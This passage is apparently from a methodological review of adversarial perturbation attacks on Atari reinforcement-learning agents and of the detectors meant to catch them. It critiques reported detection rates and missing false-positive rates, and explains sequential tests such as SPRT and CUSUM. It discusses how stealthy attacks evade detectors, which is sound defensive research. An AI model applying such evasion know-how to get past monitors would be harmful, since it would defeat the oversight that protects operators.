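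Even the number of attacked frames can be unclear. Kos and Song tested two attacks that computed a new perturbation every tenth frame. The first left the nine frames in between clean and did little harm. The second reused the last perturbation on those nine frames and worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Both could be described as attacking "every tenth frame", even though the second alters every frame.

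An attack's effect can depend more on which frames it alters than on how many. Kos and Song altered about 120 frames per game when they attacked only frames with a high estimated reward, and 125 when they attacked every tenth frame. The attack on frames with a high estimated reward was much more effective. A selective attack also gives a detector fewer chances to raise an alarm during a game.

Selecting frames can also change the detection rate per frame, because the selected frames may look unusual or be easier to attack. S-T attacks when the victim strongly prefers one action. Li and colleagues also describe attacks that use almost the opposite rule for stealth, acting only when the Q-values are close together. Layer Regression also has less to detect in those frames. To separate the effect of the perturbation from that of timing, a researcher can apply both attacks to the same frames,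 then test each again on the frames it would normally select.

This is difficult with AAT because each perturbation depends on the earlier ones. AAT needs a whole sequence of frames rather than a single stored observation.

### Whether the perturbation changed the action

The detection rates with and without failed perturbations answer different questions. Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 frames and 400 of the perturbations change the agent's action. A detector gives these results:

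| | Flagged | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action changed | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Action unchanged | 170 | 430 | 600 |
| All perturbed frames | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The rate over all the frames, 0.45, is how often the detector flags a tampered frame. This is the relevant rate for an operator who wants to know whether an attacker is present, because even a failed attack reveals one. The rate over the 400 successes, 0.70, is how often the detector flags a perturbation that affects play, which matters more if the aim is to block bad actions.

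A third figure is the share of all perturbations that change the agent's action without being flagged. Here it is 12%, or 120 of the 1,000 perturbations. If another attack changed the action in 900 of 1,000 frames and the detector flagged 70% of those, the figure would be 27%. The detection rate among successful perturbations is 70% for both attacks, but the detector would miss more than twice as many from the second.

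Papers also differ on what counts as success. Lin and colleagues counted any change of action when they tested visual foresight, and so do Li and colleagues in Deep-Attack. *ATS-O2A* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) also requires the agent's next action to differ from what it would have been without the attack. Its method tries the attack and cancels it if the next action stays the same, which helps to explain why its success rate is over 90% in most tests. Comparing its detection rate with one for FGSM that includes failed perturbations would be unfair.

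The count of successful attacks can be too high for two reasons. First, as Kos and Song point out, Pong offers six actions but they have only three different effects (up, down and no movement), so a changed action may make no difference to the game. Second, some agents choose their actions at random from the policy's probabilities. If such an agent gives "up" and "stay" a probability of 0.5 each, two draws will differ half the time even without an attack. Comparing the most probable action before and after the perturbation avoids counting these random differences as successes.

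### Attacks the detector has seen before

A detector that trains on attacked images may recognise similar attacks better than unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three older detectors on small colour photographs. They first trained each detector on the same attack they tested it on, then trained it only on FGSM and its L2 version. On the unseen attacks, the detectors' AUROC fell by at most about 0.03. All these attacks use gradients or optimisation, so the result shows only that FGSM is a reasonable substitute for similar attacks.

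Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested EPS-AD on ImageNet photographs in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*. Its AUROC was above 0.99 for all eight gradient-based and adaptive attacks, but much lower for most attacks that used generative networks. The table compares EPS-AD with their own detector, Perturbation Forgery. The first three attacks in the table use generative adversarial networks, and the last two use diffusion models.

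| Attack | EPS-AD | Perturbation Forgery | Perturbation Forgery without edge masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TTP | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| M3D | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Diff-Attack | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Diff-PGD | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Perturbation Forgery also starts from FGSM. It estimates the mean and covariance of FGSM's noise, varies them at random during training and adds the resulting noise to clean images. It then confines the noise to the main objects and sharp edges, where generative attacks tend to make their largest changes. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that confines noise to edges (last column), the detector still caught CDA, whose noise covers more of the image, but became much worse at finding the other four attacks.

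EPS-AD's AUROC of 0.15 for Diff-PGD is well below chance, so the detector usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, EPS-AD would catch fewer than one in 10,000 of these attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A detector that flagged unusually low scores instead would catch about 19%. An attack can therefore leave a clear trace and still have a detection rate near zero if the detector flags scores at the wrong end.

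These results are limited because Wang and colleagues were comparing EPS-AD with their own method, they used photographs, and some of the generative attacks had no fixed size limit. The results still give a reason for caution when interpreting AdvRL-GAN's detection rate on Atari. If EPS-AD trained its kernel on FGSM frames, FGSM and Skip were familiar attacks but AdvRL-GAN was not, so a lower rate for AdvRL-GAN could reflect a gap in the detector's training. AAT is harder to classify as familiar or unfamiliar, because it is a learned attacker but four-fifths of its training games come from gradient and optimisation attacks.

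The remedy is to train the detector several times, leaving out a different attack family each time, and to report the detection rate on the family left out. Skip and FGSM should be left out together, since they use the same perturbations.

### Scores that combine damage and stealth

Some researchers have tried to reduce the comparison to one number. In Deep-Attack, Li and colleagues use

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{success rate} - \text{share of frames attacked}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{R_u - R}{R_u - R_l},$$

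where $R$ is the return under attack and $R_u$ and $R_l$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. The second half measures damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues use almost the same formula for ATS-O2A, with their stricter definition of success.

The score can distinguish attackers with similar returns. In one pair of Pong examples from the Deep-Attack paper, the returns were −9.38 and −8.69, and every perturbation changed the action. But one attacker altered 56% of the frames and the other 15%, so their scores were 0.58 and 0.78. Because the score is a single number, it's also possible to train an attacker to maximise it, as Deep-Attack does.

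The score has serious problems as a measure of stealth, though. It defines stealth as attacking few frames and ignores the size of the perturbation, and neither paper ran a detector. If pixels run from 0 to 1, FGSM's budget of 0.1 in the ATS-O2A tests is about 25 grey levels, or eleven times the evenly spread budget for AAT. In Deep-Attack's Pong results, Carlini and Wagner's attack left the cleanest-looking images but scored only 0.15, compared with 0.98 for PGD.

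Adding the two halves also lets a high value in one offset a low value in the other. An attacker who alters 1% of the frames and changes the action each time, without lowering the return, scores 0.50. An attacker who alters every frame, always changes the action and drives the return to its minimum also scores 0.50. Replacing the share of frames with a measured detection rate would not solve this, because a harmless attack that the detector never catches would still tie with one that minimizes the return and is always caught.

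Plotting each attack's detection rate against the agent's return at several budgets shows stealth and damage separately. The plot has one curve per attack, and an attack whose curve is lower at every return is stealthier against that detector. If two curves cross, which attack is stealthier depends on how much damage the attacker wants to do. Both papers also plot their measures of damage and stealth on separate axes, and those plots are more informative than the combined scores.

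### A procedure for comparing attacks

1. Choose one victim policy and one kind of access, and use them for every attack. Repeat the comparison separately for other victims.
2. State the pixel scale, the norm and the number of values in an observation. Measure the L2 and L-infinity norms of the perturbations after any rounding.
3. Run each attack at four or five budgets, from one that barely lowers the return to one that brings it near the minimum.
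4. At each budget, record the average return, the share of frames altered and the share of perturbations that changed the effect of the agent's action.
5. Set the detector's threshold once, on clean games, and keep it for all the attacks.
6. Plot the detection rate against the return, with one curve for all altered frames and another for those that changed the action. Include intervals from resampling whole games.
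7. Repeat the test with a detector that has not trained on the attack's family.

The third step takes a lot of compute for learned attacks, which may need new training at each budget. Training once and multiplying the perturbations by a constant, such as one half, takes less. This scaling probably makes the attack look weaker at small budgets than it would be after retraining, so researchers should report which method they used.

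Some attacks will never lower the agent's return to the chosen level. For example, if black-box FGSM could not bring the DQN agent's return in Pong down to 0 even with larger budgets, it would have no detection rate at that level of damage. Its entry in the table should then be blank rather than show a rate from an attack that did less damage.

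## Reading the 2026 results for Pong, Seaquest and Qbert

In February 2026, He and colleagues used detection rates to argue that their own attack, AAT, is stealthy. They ran EPS-AD and Layer Regression on 1,000 "adversarial states" (attacked observations) from each of nine attacks, in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. The table gives all the rates they report except the one for PIA in Qbert under Layer Regression.

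| Attack | EPS-AD: Pong | EPS-AD: Seaquest | EPS-AD: Qbert | Layer Regression: Pong | Layer Regression: Seaquest | Layer Regression: Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Skip | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| S-T | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| EDGE | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| PA-AD | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
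| AdvRL-GAN | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| TSGE | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| PIA | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | – |
| AAT | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The paper doesn't specify whether each attack supplied 1,000 states per game or 1,000 in total. With 1,000 per game, two rates near 0.45 must differ by about 0.04 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, even if the frames are independent. If the three games shared the 1,000 states, the difference must be about 0.08.

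### The conclusions and the numbers

He and colleagues conclude that AAT "can effectively evade adversarial detection mechanisms". AAT has the lowest detection rate in Seaquest under both detectors, but not in Pong or Qbert. In Pong, AdvRL-GAN has a lower rate than AAT under both EPS-AD (0.43 against 0.45) and Layer Regression (0.34 against 0.35). In Qbert, PIA has a lower rate than AAT under EPS-AD (0.44 against 0.47), and AdvRL-GAN has a lower rate under Layer Regression (0.35 against 0.42).

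Most of these gaps are too small to mean much, so it would be just as wrong to call AdvRL-GAN the stealthiest attack in Pong. Averaged over the three games, AAT and PIA score almost the same under EPS-AD (0.45 and 0.46), as do AAT and AdvRL-GAN under Layer Regression (0.39 and 0.38).

The paper singles out AAT and AdvRL-GAN as the stealthier attacks and doesn't mention PIA here. Under EPS-AD, PIA is a much better example of a stealthy attack than AdvRL-GAN, because its detection rate stays between 0.44 and 0.49 in all three games. AdvRL-GAN's rate in Seaquest is 0.65, the same as Skip's, and Skip is one of the two attacks the paper describes as easy to detect. PIA's low rates make sense, since its designers built it to keep attacked observations close to normal play.

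The other attack that the paper calls easy to detect is FGSM. It reports that the rates for FGSM and Skip are above 0.70 "in most cases". Seven of the twelve rates are above 0.70, but six of those are for FGSM. Skip is above 0.70 only in Pong under EPS-AD. Its rates are 0.65 and 0.67 in the other two games, and 0.54 in Pong under Layer Regression, lower than PA-AD's 0.64. S-T has a higher rate than Skip in five of the six columns.

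Skip's low rates are puzzling because it uses FGSM's perturbations. The moments it selects may be harder for the detectors, or He and colleagues may have given it a smaller budget. The choice of states could also matter. Suppose 300 of Skip's 1,000 states in Pong were frames it had left unaltered, and Layer Regression flagged none of them. Skip's rate would then be 0.54 instead of FGSM's 0.77, even with no difference in the perturbations. The phrase "adversarial states" suggests that the test excluded such frames, but the paper doesn't describe how the states were chosen.

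Whether Skip or EDGE is stealthier depends on the detector. In all three games, EPS-AD flagged Skip more often than EDGE, while Layer Regression did the opposite. The reversal is largest in Pong, where the detection rates are 0.74 for Skip and 0.63 for EDGE under EPS-AD, but 0.54 and 0.71 under Layer Regression. One possible reason is that EPS-AD normally trains its kernel on FGSM perturbations, the kind Skip uses. EDGE's optimisation looks for a small change to the image that still changes the action, so its effects may be easier to see in the network's layers than in the pixels.

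### How the three games differ

Pong has the simplest screen of the three games. The background is flat, and only the two paddles, the ball and the score digits change. After the image is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the ball covers just a few pixels.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and rescues divers. Enemies and divers enter from both sides at different depths, so the number of objects on the screen changes constantly. The submarine has to surface regularly for oxygen, and a gauge shows how much remains. The agent has 18 actions, which combine eight directions with firing.

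Qbert takes place on a pyramid of 21 cubes against a black background. The character hops between the cubes, changing their colours while avoiding enemies. It moves only among a few fixed positions, but the cubes take up much of the screen, and their colours change during a level and again when the next one starts.

EPS-AD should have its highest detection rates on Pong, where the unchanging background should make perturbations easiest to find. For Layer Regression, the number of objects on the screen matters less than how often the agent's best actions are nearly tied, which may happen more often in Seaquest because it has 18 actions.

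### Is complexity the explanation?

He and colleagues observe that detection rates are slightly higher in Seaquest and Qbert than in Pong, and suggest that "environmental complexity" may affect how easy perturbations are to detect. The averages are consistent with this observation. Under EPS-AD, the average detection rate across the nine attacks is 0.58 in Pong, 0.63 in Seaquest and 0.59 in Qbert. Under Layer Regression, the averages without PIA are 0.55, 0.59 and 0.59.

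The rates for individual attacks don't follow the averages, though. Between Pong and Seaquest, AdvRL-GAN's rate under EPS-AD rises from 0.43 to 0.65, Skip's falls from 0.74 to 0.65 and AAT's barely changes. Between the same two games, PA-AD's rate rises by 0.14 under EPS-AD but falls by 0.19 under Layer Regression. Between Pong and Qbert, four of the EPS-AD rates rise, four fall and one stays the same. Without AdvRL-GAN, the EPS-AD average is 0.60 in both games.

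If complexity explains these changes, it must make some attacks easier to detect and others harder, and the direction must depend on the detector. That is possible, but the paper gives no mechanism for it and no measure of complexity. The direction of the averages is also the opposite of what Pong's static background would suggest.

A difference in false positive rates is a more ordinary explanation for part of the pattern. Suppose that clean and attacked scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and that EPS-AD's threshold happened to give a false positive rate of 5% in Pong and 14% in Seaquest. The AUROCs would then be:

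| Attack | Game | Reported detection rate | Assumed false positive rate | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRL-GAN | Pong | 0.43 | 5% | 0.85 |
| AdvRL-GAN | Seaquest | 0.65 | 14% | 0.85 |
| AAT | Pong | 0.45 | 5% | 0.86 |
| AAT | Seaquest | 0.43 | 14% | 0.74 |

AdvRL-GAN would be equally detectable in both games despite the 0.22 rise in its detection rate, while AAT would be much harder to detect in Seaquest even though its rate hardly changes. If the false positive rate were instead 5% in both games, AdvRL-GAN would be easier to detect in Seaquest, with an AUROC of 0.92. Readers cannot tell which case applies without the two false positive rates.

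False positive rates cannot explain all of the results, because lowering a threshold never reduces an attack's detection rate, so it cannot make AdvRL-GAN's rate rise while Skip's falls. Something else must also differ between the games, such as the size of the perturbations, the share that change the agent's action or the frames that each attack selects. Tekgul and colleagues, for example, attributed AD3's weaker results in Breakout and Freeway to short games and unchanged actions, neither of which requires a complicated screen.

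To test the complexity explanation, a researcher could choose a measure of complexity in advance, such as the average number of pixels that change between consecutive clean frames, and check whether it predicts detection rates across twenty or thirty games at a fixed false positive rate. Three games are too few because almost any property will correlate with the results by chance.

An easier test would compare frames within one game, which would avoid most of the other differences between games. For example, it could compare Seaquest frames with one enemy on the screen to frames with six, using the same policy and detector. Each group would have its own threshold, set to give the same false positive rate. If complexity matters, the detection rate should differ between the two groups.

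### Pairing detection with damage

Adjusting each attack's score for detection is one way to combine detection and damage in a single measure. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) did this when it studied attacks designed to be statistically hard to detect. Established attacks had adjusted scores close to zero because the detector caught them almost every time.

He and colleagues report damage and detection in separate tables and don't say which agent was attacked or what access the attacker had in the detection test. The table below therefore shows the two results for Pong side by side without combining them. Each range covers the DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents, which score between 19.8 and 21.0 without an attack.

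| Attack | White-box return | Black-box return | EPS-AD | Layer Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −20.5 to −19.6 | 18.4 to 20.3 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Skip | −19.4 to −15.4 | 18.0 to 20.2 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| S-T | −17.9 to −10.8 | 18.1 to 20.0 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| EDGE | −19.4 to −14.3 | −9.2 to −6.0 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| PA-AD | −21.0 to −10.0 | −15.7 to −9.3 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| AdvRL-GAN | −20.1 to −11.2 | −16.4 to −10.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
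| TSGE | −19.8 to −12.5 | −13.4 to −8.2 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| PIA | −18.3 to −17.2 | −13.0 to −9.2 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| AAT | −21.0 to −19.9 | −19.0 to −16.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

If the 1,000 states came from white-box attacks, FGSM and AAT did almost the same damage, and the detectors flagged AAT about half as often as FGSM. If they came from black-box attacks, FGSM's detection rate of 0.83 is for an attack that essentially failed, since it lowered the agent's score by less than two points.

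AAT compares well with AdvRL-GAN in either case. The two have practically the same detection rates in Pong, but AAT does more damage to the DQN and A3C agents under both kinds of access, and about the same or more to the other agents. This comparison of damage at similar detection rates is a better argument for AAT than the detection rates alone, but the paper doesn't make it when discussing stealth.

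In white-box Seaquest, every attack removes at least 87% of the score, so the attacks are harder to tell apart by the damage they do. AAT leaves the four agents with 18 to 21 points, and PA-AD leaves them with 18 to 25. EPS-AD flagged PA-AD's states at a rate of 0.66 and AAT's at 0.43, while the two rates differ by 0.06 under Layer Regression.

In white-box Qbert, TSGE comes closest to AAT's performance. Agents that score about 18,000 or more without an attack score 48 to 94 under TSGE and 51 to 60 under AAT. EPS-AD's detection rates are nearly equal, at 0.48 for TSGE and 0.47 for AAT, so they don't favor either attack. Layer Regression's detection rate is 0.06 lower for AAT than for TSGE.

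### Problems in the return tables

The black-box results for Qbert are probably wrong. For all nine attacks and all four agents, the black-box mean score equals the white-box mean to two decimal places, while the standard deviations differ. FGSM, for example, leaves the DQN agent with 165.43 ± 2.49 points under white-box access and 165.43 ± 5.46 under black-box access. In Seaquest, the means also match for the A3C, TRPO and PPO agents, but not for the DQN agent.

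A later table in the same appendix, which compares two versions of AAT, gives different black-box means:

| Game and agent | Black-box return under AAT, main comparison | Black-box return under AAT, later table |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert, DQN | 50.56 | 598.55 |
| Qbert, A3C | 60.22 | 478.35 |
| Qbert, TRPO | 58.42 | 483.21 |
| Qbert, PPO | 54.32 | 556.34 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 80.45 | 80.45 |
| Seaquest, A3C | 20.22 | 70.89 |
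| Seaquest, TRPO | 19.84 | 60.42 |
| Seaquest, PPO | 21.42 | 73.58 |

The most likely explanation is that someone copied white-box mean scores into the black-box columns of the main comparison. If the later figures are right, AAT would still be a strong attack, since the DQN agent's 599 points in Qbert are only about 3% of its clean score. But the later table covers no other attacks, so readers cannot compare AAT's black-box damage in Qbert with theirs. In Seaquest, readers can make this comparison only for the DQN agent, which scored 80 points under AAT and between 168 and 328 under the other attacks.

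The PPO agent's clean score in Qbert is 2,458.68 in the table of returns but 24,583.68 in the main text. The table is probably missing a digit. EDGE left that agent with 1,246 points, which is about half of the smaller score but only 5% of the larger one.

It is also unclear how many games each mean covers. The paper describes its results as averages over ten runs. A game of Pong always ends with a whole-number score, so the mean of ten single games can have only one decimal place. A mean of −20.31 therefore requires more than one game per run. In Qbert, scores change by at least 25 points at a time, yet the standard deviation of the DQN agent's clean score is 2.35, so either its games were nearly identical or each run averaged a great many of them. The "±" figures don't show how much scores vary from game to game, which someone would need to know to match attacks by the damage they do.

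### What the paper leaves out

The appendix to the paper is long. It gives the graphics cards, the dropout rate, the time each attack takes and the effect of changing AAT's window length. For the detection test, it repeats the description in the main text and adds the table of rates and a paragraph of discussion. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives:

- the threshold of either detector, or the rule that set it;
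- a false positive rate, or any result on clean frames;
- the victim policy;
- whether the attacks had white-box or black-box access;
- how the researchers chose the 1,000 states, how many games they came from and whether they included perturbations that failed to change the action;
- the images used to train EPS-AD's diffusion model and kernel, its number of noise levels, or the layers that Layer Regression used.

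The returns come with standard deviations, but the detection rates don't.

Other papers report some of these details. *ShuffleDetect*, which describes a detector for attacks on image classifiers, defines both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and measures the false positive rate on the clean originals of the attacked images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, which also studies attacks on Atari agents, gives the settings of its two automated detectors with their results. One of them, CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time and is run with a drift of 1.5 and a threshold of 3. With settings like these, another researcher can run the same detector on clean games and measure its false positive rate.

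Measuring the missing false positive rates would have taken little extra computation. If the test used 1,000 states per attack in each game, each detector processed 27,000 attacked frames, and adding 1,000 clean frames from each game would have increased the work by a ninth. Even at its slow speed on photographs, EPS-AD would have processed the extra 3,000 frames in about two and a half hours.

### What the table supports

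The clearest pattern in the table is that both detectors catch learned and generative attacks less often than attacks that compute each perturbation from the current frame by gradient or optimisation. The latter (FGSM, Skip, S-T and EDGE) have an average detection rate of 0.72 under both detectors. The learned and generative attacks (PA-AD, AdvRL-GAN, TSGE, PIA and AAT) average 0.51 under EPS-AD and 0.44 under Layer Regression. Gaps of 0.2 or more across three games are unlikely to be due to sampling error, even if the frames came from only a few episodes.

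Readers can compare attacks within one column without knowing the false positive rate, if He and colleagues kept the same threshold and victim for all of them. EPS-AD's training on FGSM can't explain the whole gap, because Layer Regression trains only on clean images and shows an even larger gap.

Another experiment in the paper, in which He and colleagues protected their Pong agents with MimicDiffusion, supports the same conclusion. This defence uses a diffusion model to rebuild a clean image before the agent sees it. The protected DQN agent scored between 18.4 and 19.0 under FGSM, Skip and S-T, the three attacks with the highest EPS-AD rates in Pong. It scored only 4.5 under AdvRL-GAN, 5.4 under AAT and 9.8 under PIA, the three with the lowest. EDGE, PA-AD and TSGE were in between on both measures. The attacks that EPS-AD missed most often were also the hardest for a diffusion model to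 remove, which suggests that EPS-AD's Pong rates reflect a real property of the perturbations. This evidence would be much weaker if the experiment used black-box attacks, because the black-box versions of FGSM, Skip and S-T hardly lower the score even without a defence.

The cause of the gap is still unknown. Smaller perturbations could explain much of AAT's result, but probably not AdvRL-GAN's, because its example frames differ substantially from the originals.

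The table therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper. Two detectors flagged AAT's frames much less often than FGSM's and about as often as those of the stealthiest existing attacks. If the test used white-box access, AAT also did as much damage as FGSM in Pong. The detectors' false positive rates are unknown, so nobody can tell whether a detection rate of 0.45 is low in absolute terms.

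## From single frames to a whole episode

An attacker's chance of getting through a whole game without raising an alarm depends on how many frames the attacker alters, as well as on the detection rate per frame.

Suppose one attacker alters 20 frames, and a detector flags each one independently with probability 0.35. The detector misses all 20 with probability 0.65²⁰, or about 0.0002. Another attacker alters only two frames, and the detector flags each one independently with probability 0.8. It misses both with probability 0.2², or 0.04. The two-frame attack is about 200 times as likely to escape detection, even though its per-frame detection rate is more than twice as high.

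Both figures assume that one flag is enough to raise an alarm. A false positive rate of 1% per frame would cause a false alarm in almost every clean game of 1,000 frames. Keeping false alarms to one clean game in 100 would require a false positive rate of about 0.001% per frame. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and a gap of 2, the detection rate at that threshold is only 1.2%. The detector would then catch a 20-frame attack 21% of the time and a two-frame attack 2% of the time.

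### The sequential probability ratio test

Combining weak evidence from many frames works much better than judging each frame separately. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, does this by keeping a running total of the evidence and stopping once the total is high enough to raise an alarm or low enough to treat the game as clean.

Let $r$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Each flagged frame adds $\ln(r/f)$ to the total, and each unflagged frame adds $\ln\frac{1-r}{1-f}$, which is negative. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the acceptable probabilities of a false alarm and a miss. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and classifies the game as clean when it falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$.

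With $r$ = 0.45 and $f$ = 0.05, a flagged frame adds 2.20 and an unflagged frame subtracts 0.55. For $\alpha$ = 0.001 and $\beta$ = 0.01, the two limits are 6.90 and −4.60. Four flagged frames in a row would raise an alarm, and nine unflagged frames in a row would clear the game.

If every frame is under attack, the average number of frames before a decision is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} + \beta\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}}{r\ln\frac{r}{f} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-f}}$$

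The top is 6.78 for these error limits. The bottom is the average evidence from one attacked frame, and it depends heavily on the false positive rate. The table keeps the detection rate at 0.45:

| False positive rate | Evidence per attacked frame | Frames needed | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 | 5 | 0.3 seconds |
| 5% | 0.69 | 10 | 0.7 seconds |
| 20% | 0.16 | 43 | 3 seconds |
| 30% | 0.050 | 136 | 9 seconds |
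| 40% | 0.0051 | about 1,300 | 88 seconds |

EPS-AD's detection rate for AAT in Pong is also 0.45. A defender might need less than a second or more than a minute of play to notice AAT, depending on the false positive rate, which He and colleagues don't report.

The limit $\alpha$ applies to one run of the test. With a false positive rate of 5%, the test clears a clean game after about 11 frames and must then restart to check later frames. A clean game of 1,000 frames would contain about 90 runs, so the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 9%.

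### Attacks that begin during a game

Wald's test assumes that the frames it examines are either all clean or all under attack. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, is designed for a change that begins at an unknown moment. In the form that Mittag and colleagues use in their benchmark, it is

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - \mu - k)$$

Here $s_t$ is the detector score, $\mu$ is its average in clean play and $k$ is a small allowance called the slack or drift. CUSUM raises an alarm when $g_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. In clean play, the slack pulls $g_t$ back down to zero, so old evidence doesn't build up. The last time $g_t$ was at zero gives an estimate of when the attack began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this estimate to find where the adversarial part of a text prompt starts.

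In the normal example, CUSUM with a slack of 1 and a threshold of 5 would give roughly one false alarm per 100,000 clean frames, or nearly two hours of play. It would catch a continuous attack after about six frames, compared with about 85 for a single-frame threshold with the same false alarm rate.

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, use a classical result to show how far such methods can go. If $T$ is the average time between false alarms and $I$ is the average evidence per attacked frame, then for large $T$ no method can have a worst-case average delay much below

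$$\frac{\ln T}{I}$$

and CUSUM achieves this. In the normal example, $I$ is 2 and the formula gives 5.8 frames. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only 1.2 frames to the delay. Replacing each score with a flag at a 5% false positive rate would reduce $I$ to 1.28 and increase the delay to nine frames, so it is better to add up the scores themselves.

Russo and Proutiere conclude that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should keep $I$ small, and that limiting the size of the perturbation doesn't guarantee a small $I$. They studied attackers who change the agent's actions, but the argument also applies to attackers who change its observations.

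Adding up scores helps only if each score contains some evidence. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with noise that was present throughout an episode. Partway through, successive noise values became correlated, but the noise did not get larger. PEDM, which predicts one step ahead, had an AUROC of about 0.5 in the simplest setting, and with CUSUM added it reached the 200-step limit without raising an alarm. A detector that examined ten steps at a time raised an alarm after 20 to 28 steps on average.

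### When neighbouring frames are alike

The calculations so far treat the detector's results on different frames as independent. Consecutive Atari observations overlap, so a detector that flags one clean frame will often flag the next one too.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of clean frames, but once it flags one, it has an 80% chance of flagging the next. The chance that it flags every frame in a particular run of four clean frames is then 0.026, compared with 0.000006 if the flags were independent. In the example above, four flags in a row were enough to raise an alarm, so an explosion lasting a quarter of a second could trigger one.

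Correlation can also help the attacker. If the 20 altered frames in the first example came in five groups of four, and the detector gave every frame in a group the same verdict, the attack would escape detection with probability 0.12 instead of 0.0002.

Nasvytis and colleagues set their alarm threshold without modelling the correlation. They run CUSUM on complete clean episodes, record the highest total in each and choose a threshold that only 1% of the episodes exceed. However, their published pseudocode lets the total fall below zero when setting the threshold but not when looking for attacks. This would make the threshold too low and cause more false alarms than intended, so anyone using the method should apply the same rule in both places.

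CUSUM is also sensitive to slow rises in score during clean play, which Mittag and colleagues found in many detectors. In the normal example, a late-game rise of more than one standard deviation would exceed the slack and, if it lasted, eventually cause a false alarm. ACTI avoids this by comparing scores with clean scores from the same point in the episode.

### Attacks that need only a few frames

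CUSUM is poorly suited to brief attacks. With the settings above, it would detect a two-frame attack only about 2% of the time.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed attacks of this kind in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their critical point attack, the attacker trains a model to predict how the game will continue. At each step, the attacker uses it to predict the damage from every sequence of wrong actions they could cause over the next few frames. In Pong and Breakout, the damage measure combines the distance between paddle and ball with how likely the ball is to get past. If the predicted damage from a sequence exceeds a threshold, the attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's optimisation to cause those actions. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the frame unchanged.

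Two altered frames were enough in Pong and Breakout, and one was enough to crash a car in the driving simulator TORCS. The strategically timed attack (S-T) needed six frames in Pong, five in Breakout and about 80 in TORCS. Sun and colleagues also trained an "antagonist" that learns when to attack and doesn't need a damage measure designed for each game. It needed three frames in both Atari games.

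The Atari figures appear to be for one missed ball or one lost life. An agent has to miss 21 balls to lose a game of Pong, so at two altered frames per miss, an attacker would have to alter 42 frames. Sun and colleagues argue that attacking fewer frames is stealthier, but they didn't test a detector.

We would learn little about such an attack from a per-frame detection rate. Suppose the attack alters 42 of a game's 1,000 frames, and the detector has a detection rate of 0.45 and a false positive rate of 0.05. It would flag about 67 frames in the attacked game and about 50 in a clean one. A threshold on the total number of flags, set to give a false alarm in 1% of clean games, would catch this attack about half the time. But the alarm would usually come after the agent had lost most of the points.

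Even a perfect detector may be too late to prevent a single missed ball or a car crash. Two frames of Pong last 0.13 seconds, so the defence would have to block the first bad action.

However, He et al. found that Skip, S-T and EDGE, which all choose which frames to attack, did less damage than FGSM. They attribute this to the difficulty of locating critical states.

### Two alarms over time in Freeway

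*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) tests alarms over time on an Atari game. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate realistic false game frames. One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the real history and changes details, such as adding a car in Freeway. The other, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames the agent has already received, so the agent sees a consistent imaginary game.

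Both detectors measure the Wasserstein-1 distance between consecutive frames, which is the least work needed to turn one image into the other by moving brightness around. They use it in different ways:

- The MAD detector takes the median distance in clean play and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a distance and that median. It raises an alarm when three distances in a row exceed the median by more than five MADs.
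- The CUSUM detector adds up deviations from clean play, with the drift and threshold given earlier (1.5 and 3).

The two detectors produced the same result for all eleven attacks. The table also lists the average distance under each attack and the return of an agent protected by a diffusion-based defence. An undefended agent scores 34.1 when it is not attacked.

| Attack | Average distance (thousandths) | Return | Verdict of both detectors |
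|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.81 | 30.0 | Undetected |
| PGD, 15/255 | 1.63 | 29.0 | Detected |
| MinBest, 1/255 | 0.88 | 30.2 | Detected |
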